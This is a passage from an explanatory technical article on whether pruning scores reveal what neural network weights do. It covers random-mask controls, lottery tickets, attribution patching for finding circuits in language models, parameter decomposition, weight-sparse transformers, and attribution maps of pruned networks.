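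Before training, a weight's magnitude is random. Standard initialization draws some layers' weights from a wider range than others, so pruning by magnitude at that point removes more weights from the layers with a narrow range. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same range, magnitudes no longer differed systematically between layers, and pruning by magnitude did no better than random pruning.

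Reversing the rankings, so that the highest-scoring weights were removed first, did lower accuracy for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow. This is compatible with the shuffling result, because reversing a ranking also changes how many weights are removed from each layer. For GraSP, even reversing the ranking made no difference to accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the score.

There doesn't even seem to be one correct fraction of weights to remove from each layer. In ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, SynFlow removed less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP removed more than 60%, yet all four methods finished within a percentage point of each other in accuracy.

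Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, reached the same result independently and added a stricter control. They computed the scores on images with random labels and shuffled pixels, then trained the pruned networks on the real CIFAR-10 images. For SNIP and GraSP, the networks were as accurate as when the scores came from real data, so their accuracy did not depend on the scores capturing anything specific to the real images.

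They then did without a score. Their formula for a ResNet keeps a share of layer l in proportion to

(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1)

where L is the number of layers, apart from the output layer, which keeps 30% of its weights. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would keep about 2.6 times the share of the fifth. Within each layer, they chose the surviving weights at random. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks did about as well as those that SNIP and GraSP produced.

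Individual weights can still be chosen well at or near the start of training. *Concrete Ticket Search*, the method in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), searches for a mask at this stage. On ResNet-20, its masks consistently beat shuffled versions of themselves, especially at high sparsity. It kept about the same fraction of each layer as other methods did, which suggests that its advantage came from the choice of weights. So the four earlier scores failed this test because of what they measure in an untrained network, and some weights in such a network may still be better to keep than others.

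### Scores computed after training

The choice of weights matters more when pruning happens after training. Frankle and colleagues pruned a trained ResNet-20 by magnitude in one step and retrained it on the full learning-rate schedule. It matched the original's accuracy with up to 73.8% of the weights removed, but only up to 49% with a shuffled mask or new starting values. Between those two levels, matching the original's accuracy is evidence that the magnitude ranking picked out useful weights. Below 49%, a shuffled mask does just as well, so matching accuracy is not evidence of which weights mattered. Many published pruning results fall in a range where the network can do without weights almost anywhere, so interpreting them requires a control such as a shuffled mask.

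The difference appeared early. Pruning by magnitude became sensitive to shuffling after between 4,000 and 10,000 training steps, out of more than 60,000.

These experiments also applied SNIP's formula to trained networks, where it is the ordinary first-order Taylor score, with mixed results. With scores from the end of training, the unshuffled mask did slightly better than the shuffled one on ResNet-20, about the same on VGG-16 and clearly better on ResNet-18. Frankle and colleagues also pruned at various points in training, at one high sparsity per network, and describe SNIP's behaviour there as very similar to magnitude's. Their version may put the score at a disadvantage because it averages the gradient over a batch before computing the score, which lets the examples' gradients cancel, as on the two kiosk days.

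Su and colleagues ran a different check on trained networks. They kept the mask fixed, shuffled the values of the surviving weights within each layer, and retrained. The table compares the result for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with several other methods. The full network reached 94.6% accuracy.

| How the weights were chosen | Starting values for retraining | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
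| SNIP, before training | Original starting values | 92.8 | 91.2 | 87.9 |
| Random within layers, by formula | Original starting values | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| Magnitude, after training | Original starting values | 92.6 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Magnitude, after training | Trained values | 94.1 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| Magnitude, after training | Trained values, shuffled | 92.4 | 91.3 | 88.5 |

The mask chosen by weight magnitude beat a random mask only when the surviving weights kept their trained values. When those weights were shuffled or reset to their initial values, it did no better than a random mask that kept a sensible fraction of the weights in each layer. But shuffling shows only that trained values belong in particular positions, and doesn't test whether the magnitude ranking chose the right positions.

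OBD also did well on this network, with 94.2%, 93.3% and 90.3% at the three sparsities, each within about half a point of magnitude, although the two scores rank weights by different quantities. *A Comparative Study of Neural Network Compression* (Baktash, Natale and Viennot, 2019) compared the two on small networks for handwritten digits, retraining between many rounds of pruning. Magnitude did at least as well as OBD throughout, and better when very few weights remained. In the original OBD experiments, which didn't retrain the network, pruning by OBD had done much less damage than pruning by magnitude. We therefore can't use accuracy after retraining to judge which score better identifies the weights the trained network relied on. Neither comparison included a shuffled version of OBD's mask.

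### Lottery tickets and different training runs

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy without more training steps when trained by itself from the same starting weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for such a subnetwork by training the full network, removing its smallest weights and resetting the rest to their starting values. They called it a "winning ticket" because its starting weights happened to make training effective.

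Reinitialising the remaining weights tests the hypothesis. In a small digit-recognition network cut to 21% of its weights, winning tickets were half a percentage point more accurate than the same masks with new starting values, and reached their lowest validation loss 2.5 times faster. If this holds generally, pruning scores computed after training identify weights that had favourable starting values. The scores would then be evidence of how the network learned, as well as of which connections it ended up using.

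In larger networks, a winning ticket does not always outperform the same pruned network reinitialised with new random weights. Liu and colleagues compared the two on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10, removing 80% of the weights. With a small learning rate, the winning ticket reached 90.9% accuracy and the reinitialised network 89.7%. With the larger rate that engineers normally use for this task, they reached 91.8% and 91.7%, and the ticket's advantage disappeared. Su and colleagues found that they could shuffle such a ticket's mask, or find the ticket by training on scrambled images, without losing accuracy. Resetting the weights to their values from slightly later in training works better. Frankle and colleagues reset them to their values after 1,000 to 2,000 steps in their smaller networks, and the results matched those of ordinary pruning after training.

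*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that many studies support the hypothesis, but that the field has no agreed experimental setting. The learning-rate result shows why a shared setting matters.

If a mask is useful only with values from its own training run, a second run from different starting weights would presumably produce a different mask. This is hard to check by comparing the masks directly, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. The kiosk's warmth unit might be third in its layer in one run and eighth in another, so a position-by-position comparison would show a difference even if the two masks kept equivalent connections. A fair comparison would first have to match up the units that have the same function.

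Liu and colleagues counted the channels that survived in each layer. They trained VGG-16 five times on CIFAR-10 and used Network Slimming to remove 60% of the channels each time. The third and fourth layers kept essentially all of their 128 channels in every run. The eighth kept an average of 217 out of 512, with a spread of 6.6 between runs, and the tenth kept 63 out of 512, with a spread of 1.9. The ranking therefore located this architecture's spare capacity consistently across runs, much as Le Cun and colleagues had used a chart of OBD scores to find a layer they could remove. The surviving channels may still have done different jobs in each run. The location also depends on the score used. Yeom and colleagues found that the Taylor score and magnitude placed VGG-16's spare capacity at opposite ends of the network.

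### Replaceable parts can still be in use

Someone who reads a pruning ranking as a description of the trained network can reply that all these controls change the network before testing it. Suppose the kiosk network has its warmth unit and a spare unit that also receives the forecast but has an outgoing weight of zero. The warmth unit supplies all 40 of the predicted sales on a 25-degree day, so any sensible score ranks it first. If an engineer deletes the warmth unit and keeps the spare, the loss for that day rises to 1,600. With retraining, though, the spare unit can learn to output the degrees above 15, and its outgoing weight can grow to 4, which makes the predictions as good as before. After retraining, a random choice between the two units would do as well as the ranking, even though the ranking correctly identified the unit that the original network used.

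This reply seems right. Successful retraining with a random mask shows that the deleted weights were not necessary, but it doesn't show what they were doing or how much damage deleting them did at first. So the controls don't refute the claim that a ranking shows what weights do or what happens when they are removed. For the same reason, accuracy after retraining can't be used to support that claim.

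Most of the controls also test large sets of weights at once, which limits what they show about whether particular weights are necessary. At 75% pruning, every method in Mittal and colleagues' VGG-16 experiment lost at least 25 points of accuracy. Random pruning did about as well as pruning by score, but an untested set of channels might have done better.

Some of these questions can be tested with fewer confounds in language models, because engineers often prune them with SparseGPT or Wanda and don't retrain. Retraining therefore can't make up for a bad choice of weights. The fraction of weights kept in each layer can't explain Wanda's results either, because Wanda removes the same share of every row in every layer. A suitable control is a random mask that keeps the same number of weights in each row, with no further training. The experiments described here all used image networks, so their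 results don't carry over directly to language models pruned without retraining.

A score that beats a random mask in a language model may still rank most weights arbitrarily. A random mask that removes half the weights deletes about half of those attached to the model's few very large input features, while Wanda keeps nearly all of them. A score could therefore beat the random mask by protecting only this small group. That would show that the score can find some weights whose removal does great damage, but not that the middle of its ranking is informative.

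## Do the scores find the parts of a language model that do a task?

Interpretability researchers often look for the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. They call these parts and the connections between them a circuit. The fastest common way to find a circuit is to rank the model's parts by a first-order Taylor score, so researchers can use circuits to test pruning scores without retraining.

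In indirect object identification (IOI), a much-studied task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 Small's Name Mover Heads do part of this job. Researchers measure success by subtracting the logit (the model's raw score for a word) of "John" from that of "Mary". They also write a corrupted prompt, in which a third name replaces the second "John", so that the model has no good reason to prefer either "Mary" or "John".

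An interchange intervention tests one part by running the model on the original prompt with that part's activation from the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference drops sharply, the part carries information the model uses to choose the name. Most papers call this activation patching, but "direct patching" distinguishes it more clearly from attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute.

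Direct patching needs a separate run for every part. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between the attention heads and fully connected layers of GPT-2 Small. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

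### A Taylor score between two prompts

Write z for a part's activation on the original prompt, z′ for its activation on the corrupted prompt, and M for the task measure. Direct patching replaces z with z′ and measures the change in M. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient at z:

(z′ − z) × ∂M/∂z

If the activation is a list of numbers, we multiply entry by entry and add the products. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every part of the model at once.

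Pruning sets the activation to zero, so z′ = 0 and the estimate becomes −z × ∂M/∂z. When M is the loss, this is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance, and its absolute value is the first-order Taylor score. Kramár and colleagues cite the 2016 pruning paper by Molchanov and colleagues as one of the method's sources and, like that paper, take the absolute value before averaging.

Suppose a head's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the logit difference is 0.5. Attribution patching predicts a change of (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1, while the pruning version predicts (0 − 3) × 0.5 = −1.5. If the activation is 3 on both prompts, the pruning version still predicts −1.5, but attribution patching predicts no change. Such a head supports the answer without helping to distinguish the prompts, like the kiosk unit that adds 30 sales every day.

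The logit difference is not what training minimised, so its gradient doesn't average out to zero as the loss gradient does. Some researchers prefer to measure KL divergence, which compares the altered model's probabilities with the unaltered model's. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that attribution patching fails with this measure. The divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, when the model is unaltered, so the gradient there is zero on every prompt, and taking absolute values can't help.

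### Flat slopes and cancelling effects

An attention head scores each earlier word, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head attends to only two words. "Mary" has a score of 8 on the original prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and the other word always has a score of 0. The attention weight on "Mary" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 0.9997, on the original prompt, and patching in the corrupted score lowers it to 0.119. If the logit difference is 4 times this attention weight, patching lowers the logit difference by 3.52.

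Attribution patching uses the slope of the softmax at a score of 8, which is only 0.000335 because the weight is already close to its maximum. The estimated drop in the logit difference is 10 × 0.000335 × 4, or 0.013, which is about 260 times too small. The pruning version underestimates the effect for the same reason. Setting the score to zero would lower the weight to 0.5 and reduce the logit difference by 2, but the estimated reduction is 0.011.

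Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights. The parts that attribution patching badly underrated were often queries and keys, the vectors whose product gives an attention score. They correct this by recomputing the attention weight exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives (0.119 − 0.9997) × 4 = −3.52, the right answer. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

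An important part can also score low because its effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference directly, and a later layer responds by subtracting 2.7, as often happens when layers repair or correct each other. The head's total effect is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 11%, the estimated response is 2.997 and the estimated total effect is 0.003, a hundredth of the true value.

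To undo the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues compute the score once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and then average the absolute values. In a model with 12 layers, blocking the later layer gives 3, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.003. Their formula divides the sum by 11, so the head's score is about 0.28. This is close to 0.3 only by coincidence, but the head no longer ranks near the bottom. Of the three worst-missed neurons that this correction recovered in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect on the output, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why it was missed.

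These errors matter more for pruning than for interpretability. A researcher looking for the most important parts can patch the top few hundred directly and discard any that the score overrated, but pruning removes the lowest-scoring parts, including any important ones that the score wrongly ranked low. Kramár and colleagues propose a check for important parts that the score missed. They patch many random sets of low-scoring parts, compare the average effect of sets that contain a given part with that of sets that don't, and calculate an upper bound on how large a missed effect could be. The check assumes that the effects of separate parts roughly add up.

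Hanna and colleagues used integrated gradients, a technique from work on attribution maps, to deal with flat slopes. They blend the two prompts' input vectors in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. If the blending moves the score for "Mary" evenly from −2 to 8, the slopes at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 average 0.075, and the estimated drop is 10 × 0.075 × 4 = 3.0. That is below 3.52 but much closer to it than 0.013 is. Five blends were enough in their experiments. The method also works with KL divergence, because the blended prompts have nonzero gradients.

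### Estimates against direct patching

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to the connections between parts of a model rather than to whole parts. They compared the estimates with direct patching on a small model with four attention layers, which had to complete the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects. In the outliers they examined, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the slope at the start overstated the full effect.

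Hanna and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. Integrated gradients had a correlation above 0.8 with direct patching on every task, and plain attribution patching always had a lower one. But when they compared the rankings of all 32,491 connections, plain attribution patching agreed better with direct patching. Integrated gradients did better only among roughly the top 50. Most connections have almost no effect on any one task, so a correlation over the whole ranking mostly reflects the order of those connections. The same problem affects the rank correlations that pruning researchers report. A score could have a mediocre correlation over 4,224 channels and still identify the 50 most important ones, or have a high correlation and fail to identify them.

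Kramár and colleagues measured how many runs it takes to find the parts with the largest true effects, counting both the runs that estimate the effects and the direct patching that confirms them. On Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of parts. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of ordinary text. Its individual estimates can be far off, but it narrows the search very well.

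### Known circuits and a planted one

For a few tasks, researchers had already worked out circuits by hand. The one for IOI in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Syed and colleagues used three such circuits to compare attribution patching with ACDC, a method that tests connections by direct patching and removes those with little effect. Attribution patching recovered the known circuit better on two of the three tasks. On the Python task, the best results came from removing most of the connections with attribution patching and then testing the rest with ACDC.

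In 2019, Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig proposed an importance score for choosing which attention heads to prune. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) groups this score with attribution patching because both use the gradient to estimate the contributions of all the parts at once. Circuit researchers used the score as a baseline from the start, and Syed and colleagues report that ACDC outperformed it.

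Hand-made circuits are a questionable standard to match, because people may have missed parts of them. Hanna and colleagues prefer to measure faithfulness by corrupting every connection outside the circuit and checking how much of the model's performance on the task survives, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is the fully corrupted one. On IOI, circuits from direct patching soon passed 0.8 as connections were added, while those from attribution patching, with or without integrated gradients, levelled off at 0.6. On subject–verb agreement, circuits from plain attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. They had left out one essential connection, from the input to the model's first fully connected layer.

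Two circuits can also share many parts without being interchangeable. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming the country of a capital city with the one for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The overlap between their heads and layers was 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Similarly, two pruning masks with a large overlap may produce networks that behave quite differently if one mask omits a crucial connection.

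Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested several scores on four tasks and four language models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. For each method, they built circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and measured how far faithfulness was from 1 on average across these sizes, so zero is the best possible result.

They also trained a model to do IOI with a circuit they had designed, so they knew exactly which connections belonged to it. In that model, they measured how often a connection in the circuit scored higher than one outside it. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores should get about 0.5. The table gives some of the results.

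| Score | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Better result is* | *lower* | *lower* | *lower* | *higher* |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Direct patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, values from a corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
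| Integrated gradients over blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole heads and layers | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Gradient scores for connections clearly beat random scores in every case, which is good evidence that Taylor scores can find the parts a language model uses for a task. Integrated gradients over blended prompts did best on average. But direct patching, which the gradient methods approximate, did badly on Qwen and ranked the planted circuit's connections below the others more often than not. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for direct patching because it is so slow. They also note that it tests connections one at a time and so ignores their interactions. Small differences in the last column mean little, because there was only one planted circuit and random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5.

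Two rows are directly relevant to pruning. On GPT-2 Small, the result was about ten times worse when the replacement values were averages instead of values from a matched prompt. Pruning replaces values with zero, which Mueller and colleagues did not test, and usually averages its scores over general text. Scoring whole heads and layers was also much less successful than scoring connections. Including a head means including all its outgoing connections, even if the task needs only one of them. A ranking of heads may therefore correctly show that a head matters for a task, but it shows only roughly how.

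*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes an open competition run by the benchmark's makers. Combining several methods worked particularly well, and so did filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. The result on filtering fits the instability that Yeom and colleagues found in Taylor rankings. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses attribution patching only for a first selection, then learns a mask over the remaining connections. It reports a 46% reduction in time with no loss of faithfulness.

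Unlike a set of scores, a learned mask has all its entries adjusted together in training, so it can account for how parts interact. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* learns masks for whole blocks and single neurons at once and finds smaller circuits than earlier methods did.

None of these methods explains what the selected parts do. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, finding circuits is increasingly automated, but explaining them still largely requires people.

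### One weight in several functions

Hatefi and colleagues extract circuits made of individual weights. They score each weight by its LRP relevance on examples of one task, then delete the lowest-scoring weights as long as the model's performance on the task stays above a threshold. The same procedure compresses the model when they use general text instead of task examples. To remove an unwanted behaviour such as writing toxic text, they compare the scores from toxic and ordinary examples and delete the weights that matter mainly for the toxic ones.

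They argue that such a circuit is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on any single input. But the threshold ensures only that the remaining weights can do the task, and Hanna and colleagues point out that many different circuits can be equally faithful.

A further problem is that one weight may serve several functions. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with these weights:

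| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Output 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose also that the inputs are always either equal or opposite. When both are 1, both outputs are 6. When they are 1 and −1, the outputs are 2 and −2. The layer therefore does two jobs, and we can write its weights as the sum of two tables, one for each job. The table for equal inputs has 3 in every position, and the table for opposite inputs has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Each table outputs 0 for the other kind of input.

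Deleting the two smallest weights damages both jobs. It changes the outputs from 6 to 4 for equal inputs, and from 2 and −2 to 4 and −4 for opposite inputs. Deleting weights can't remove one job and leave the other intact, whichever weights are chosen. Subtracting the second table would do so exactly, but it changes all four weights and sets none of them to zero. A score for each weight can't show this division between the two jobs, however accurately it predicts the effect of deleting that weight.

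### Scoring components instead of weights

Parameter decomposition looks for tables like these in trained networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a network's weights form one long list of numbers with no obvious division into parts. It assumes that the network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, so it looks for components that account for each output with as few of them as possible.

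A simpler approach is singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a table as a sum of simple ones. It would find the right components in the example above, but it yields at most two components for a two-by-two table, so it could not separate three mechanisms that shared the same four weights. It also treats each layer separately, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out, while a mechanism may span several layers.

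That paper introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Training adjusts a set of components until they add up to the original weights and only a few are needed for each input. For each input, the method scores every component with gradients and runs the network again using only the sum of the few highest-scoring ones. Training then pushes the output of this reduced network towards the original output. The method uses the kind of gradient score that can fail when a softmax is saturated, but applies it to components instead of single weights.

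*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same goal but uses a different method. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method learns a function that predicts how important each component is for an input, instead of always keeping a fixed number of top-scoring components. It also uses the simplest kind of component, in which one pattern of inputs produces one pattern of outputs, as in both tables of the example.

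*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) also requires that removing the inactive components in any combination leaves the output unchanged. This is stricter than testing removals one at a time. In the capped kiosk network on a 25-degree day, removing either warmth unit alone doesn't change the output, so both would count as inactive if tested separately. Removing both does change the output, so under the stricter requirement at least one of them has to count as active.

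This work began with toy models, and by 2026 researchers had decomposed a language model with four blocks and 28 million weights, not counting the table that represents words. That is still tiny by current standards. The targeted version saves computation by looking only for the mechanisms that handle a chosen set of inputs. So far, these methods are more helpful for deciding what to score than for working out how to compute the scores in a large model.

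### Curvature along shared directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used loss curvature, the quantity behind OBD, to separate a model's memorised text from its more general abilities. They approximated the Hessian of each weight table in the fully connected layers from how the table's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. This gives directions that each pair a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and a curvature for each direction. The approximate Hessian has no cross terms between these directions, so OBD's diagonal approximation would drop nothing from it if applied along them.

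Earlier work had found that the loss curves sharply around individual memorised examples, but Merullo and colleagues found that directions used for memorisation are flat on average. Both can be true if each example has its own sharp direction. For example, if each of 1,000 memorised passages has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and none along the others, the average curvature along each direction is 0.1. A direction that every passage uses with a curvature of 1 has an average ten times as large, so it ranks higher.

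The test used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight language model with public training data, and passages that the model could continue word for word. At one late layer, activations along the half of the directions with the lowest curvature were 23% higher on average for memorised passages than for ordinary text. Along the 10% with the highest curvature, activations were 26% higher for ordinary text. The directions did not cleanly separate the two kinds of text, but the pattern was more orderly than the one from singular value decomposition.

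They then edited the model by keeping only the high-curvature directions. The edit suppressed recitation of memorised text, including passages that the researchers hadn't targeted, more effectively than a recent method designed for the purpose. The edited model could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text, but it was consistently worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory.

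The edit ranks directions by curvature alone, whereas OBD would also multiply by the square of the weight along each direction. Even so, the result is a warning that directions at the low end of any ranking based on average curvature can carry knowledge the model needs only rarely, as Mozer and Smolensky's exception unit did.

### Training the network to be sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to have few connections, rather than looking for simple parts in an ordinary network. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. In effect, they pruned by magnitude throughout training, so the network had to learn its tasks with few connections per neuron.

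They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they learned a mask that kept the loss low with as few neurons and channels as possible, and froze every deleted part at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, by contrast, pruning a trained vision transformer did not separate its circuits. Limiting connections during training pushed the network to organise itself differently, which deleting weights afterwards does not do.

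The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the string began, then copies the second neuron's value to the end. Freezing everything outside the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and removing only the circuits severely damaged it.

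A second example gives stronger evidence, because Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict mistakes that a ranking of parts by importance could not have predicted. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes it with two. If the same 2 brackets are spread over 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, and the model should wrongly close the list with one. Gao and colleagues found that long lists do cause this error, both in the unpruned model and in ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment causes the opposite error.

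Scoring single weights seems to make more sense in weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether individual weights can be explained in sparse models and, for comparison, in ordinary ones such as Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained, far more than in the ordinary ones, where a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

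Even in these sparse models, some concepts remain spread over several parts that also do other work. The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient. The researchers therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. This shows that the ordinary model uses the same distinction, but not that a similar circuit computes it.

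## Do pruned networks use the same features of the input as the originals?

If a network makes no use of its lowest-scoring weights, deleting them should change neither its answers nor the input features it relies on. For example, a network that recognised dogs by their appearance should not start relying on the lawn behind them. Researchers test this by comparing attribution maps, or what individual units respond to, before and after pruning. Most retrain the pruned network before making the comparison, so they measure the combined effect of deleting weights and retraining the rest.

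### A changed map can still be accurate

Suppose the kiosk's owner only wants to know whether to order extra stock. A small network adds the contributions of two units and outputs yes if the total is above 30. The warmth unit contributes 40 on a 25-degree day, and a holiday unit contributes 40 when the schools are closed. On a 25-degree day in the holidays, the total is 80, and a map that divides credit in proportion to each unit's contribution gives half to the temperature and half to the calendar. If an engineer deletes the holiday unit, the total falls to 40 and the output is still yes, but the map now gives all the credit to the temperature.

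The pruned network's map differs from the original's and is sharper, because it credits one input instead of two. It is also faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the pruned network, which no longer uses the calendar. The change in the map is good evidence that the original network used the holiday unit, although its answer that day didn't depend on it.

Matching saliency maps don't show that a pruned network uses the same features as the original. A method that always highlighted the centre of a picture would produce identical maps before and after pruning, and neither would show which features the network used.

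### Maps of a heavily pruned network

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, pruned a VGG-16 that labels the objects in photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset in which one picture can contain several kinds of object. In each of 16 rounds they deleted the smallest fifth of the remaining weights and fine-tuned the network for 30 passes through the data, which left about 3% of the weights.

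The maps come from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse map of the picture. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class's score over all positions to get one weight. It then multiplies each channel's activations by its weight, adds up the channels at each position and sets negative values to zero. The first-order Taylor score also combines activations and gradients, but it does so over positions, to get one number per channel.

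Pascal VOC includes hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 1,449 pictures that the network had not trained on. Park and colleagues measured how often a point inside the outline had a higher value on the attribution map than a point outside it, which would be 50% for a random map. This overlap fell from 88.79% for the original network to 84.13% for the pruned one (84.72% in the paper's appendix). The highest point of the map fell inside the outline 80.2% of the time before pruning and 75.4% after. For maps from three other attribution methods, including LRP, the overlap fell by between two and four percentage points.

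A direct comparison of the pruned network's Grad-CAM maps with the original's gave a cosine similarity of 0.790. This overstates how alike the maps are, because Grad-CAM maps contain no negative values, so even unrelated maps can't have a negative similarity. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75. Real maps have large areas near zero, so unrelated ones would probably be less similar.

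The pruned network also classified pictures less accurately, with its mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks pictures with an object above those without it, falling from 91.83 to 87.42. Park and colleagues counted only the pictures that each network labelled correctly, since maps for wrong answers tend to break down. This helps, but a weakened network may also label pictures correctly for worse reasons, so the same damage may have worsened both the maps and the accuracy.

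Their ImageNet experiment separates the two better. They deleted 60% of the weights in one step and fine-tuned for ten passes. Accuracy fell only from 73.37% to 73.31%, but the overlap with object outlines fell from 81.64 to 76.01. This time they could not exclude images the network misclassified, because the labels that came with the outlines did not match the network's classes.

The cosine similarity between the old and new ImageNet maps was 0.975, so by that measure they had hardly changed. The two results are compatible, because cosine similarity depends mostly on a map's highest values, while the overlap depends on the order of all of them. For example, if a picture has two dog patches followed by two grass patches, and the map's values change from 10, 1, 0.5 and 0 to 10, 0.5, 1 and 0, the cosine similarity is 0.998. But the second dog patch now has a lower value than the first grass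 patch, so one of the four comparisons between dog and grass patches is wrong and the overlap falls from 100 to 75.

Park and colleagues suggested that compression forces a network to replace its usual procedures with shortcuts that people can't understand. Their measurements don't establish this, because an object's outline shows where the object is, and the network may use other parts of the image. If a network recognises buses partly by the road under them, an accurate map of what it uses should extend beyond the outline of the bus.

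### Training the pruned network to keep its maps

Park and colleagues then tried to preserve the maps by adding a penalty to the loss during fine-tuning. If P is the pruned network's Grad-CAM map for a picture and O is the original's, the penalty is

β × ‖P/‖P‖ − O/‖O‖‖

where ‖P‖ is the square root of the sum of the map's squared values and β sets the penalty's strength. Dividing by ‖P‖ and ‖O‖ means that only the pattern counts, not the overall intensity. In the version that did best overall, they also left out randomly chosen channels while computing the map, so that the pruned network could not simply learn to imitate the map's surface.

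They tried the penalty after magnitude pruning and after channel pruning, in which they deleted the 70% of channels with the smallest weights at once and fine-tuned for 60 passes.

| Network | Mean average precision | Overlap with outlines | Highest point inside outline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-16 | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21 |
| 97% of weights removed | 87.42 | 84.13 | 75.43 |
| 97% of weights removed, with penalty | 89.96 | 88.45 | 79.25 |
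| 70% of channels removed | 83.76 | 79.98 | 75.29 |
| 70% of channels removed, with penalty | 89.07 | 88.34 | 81.08 |

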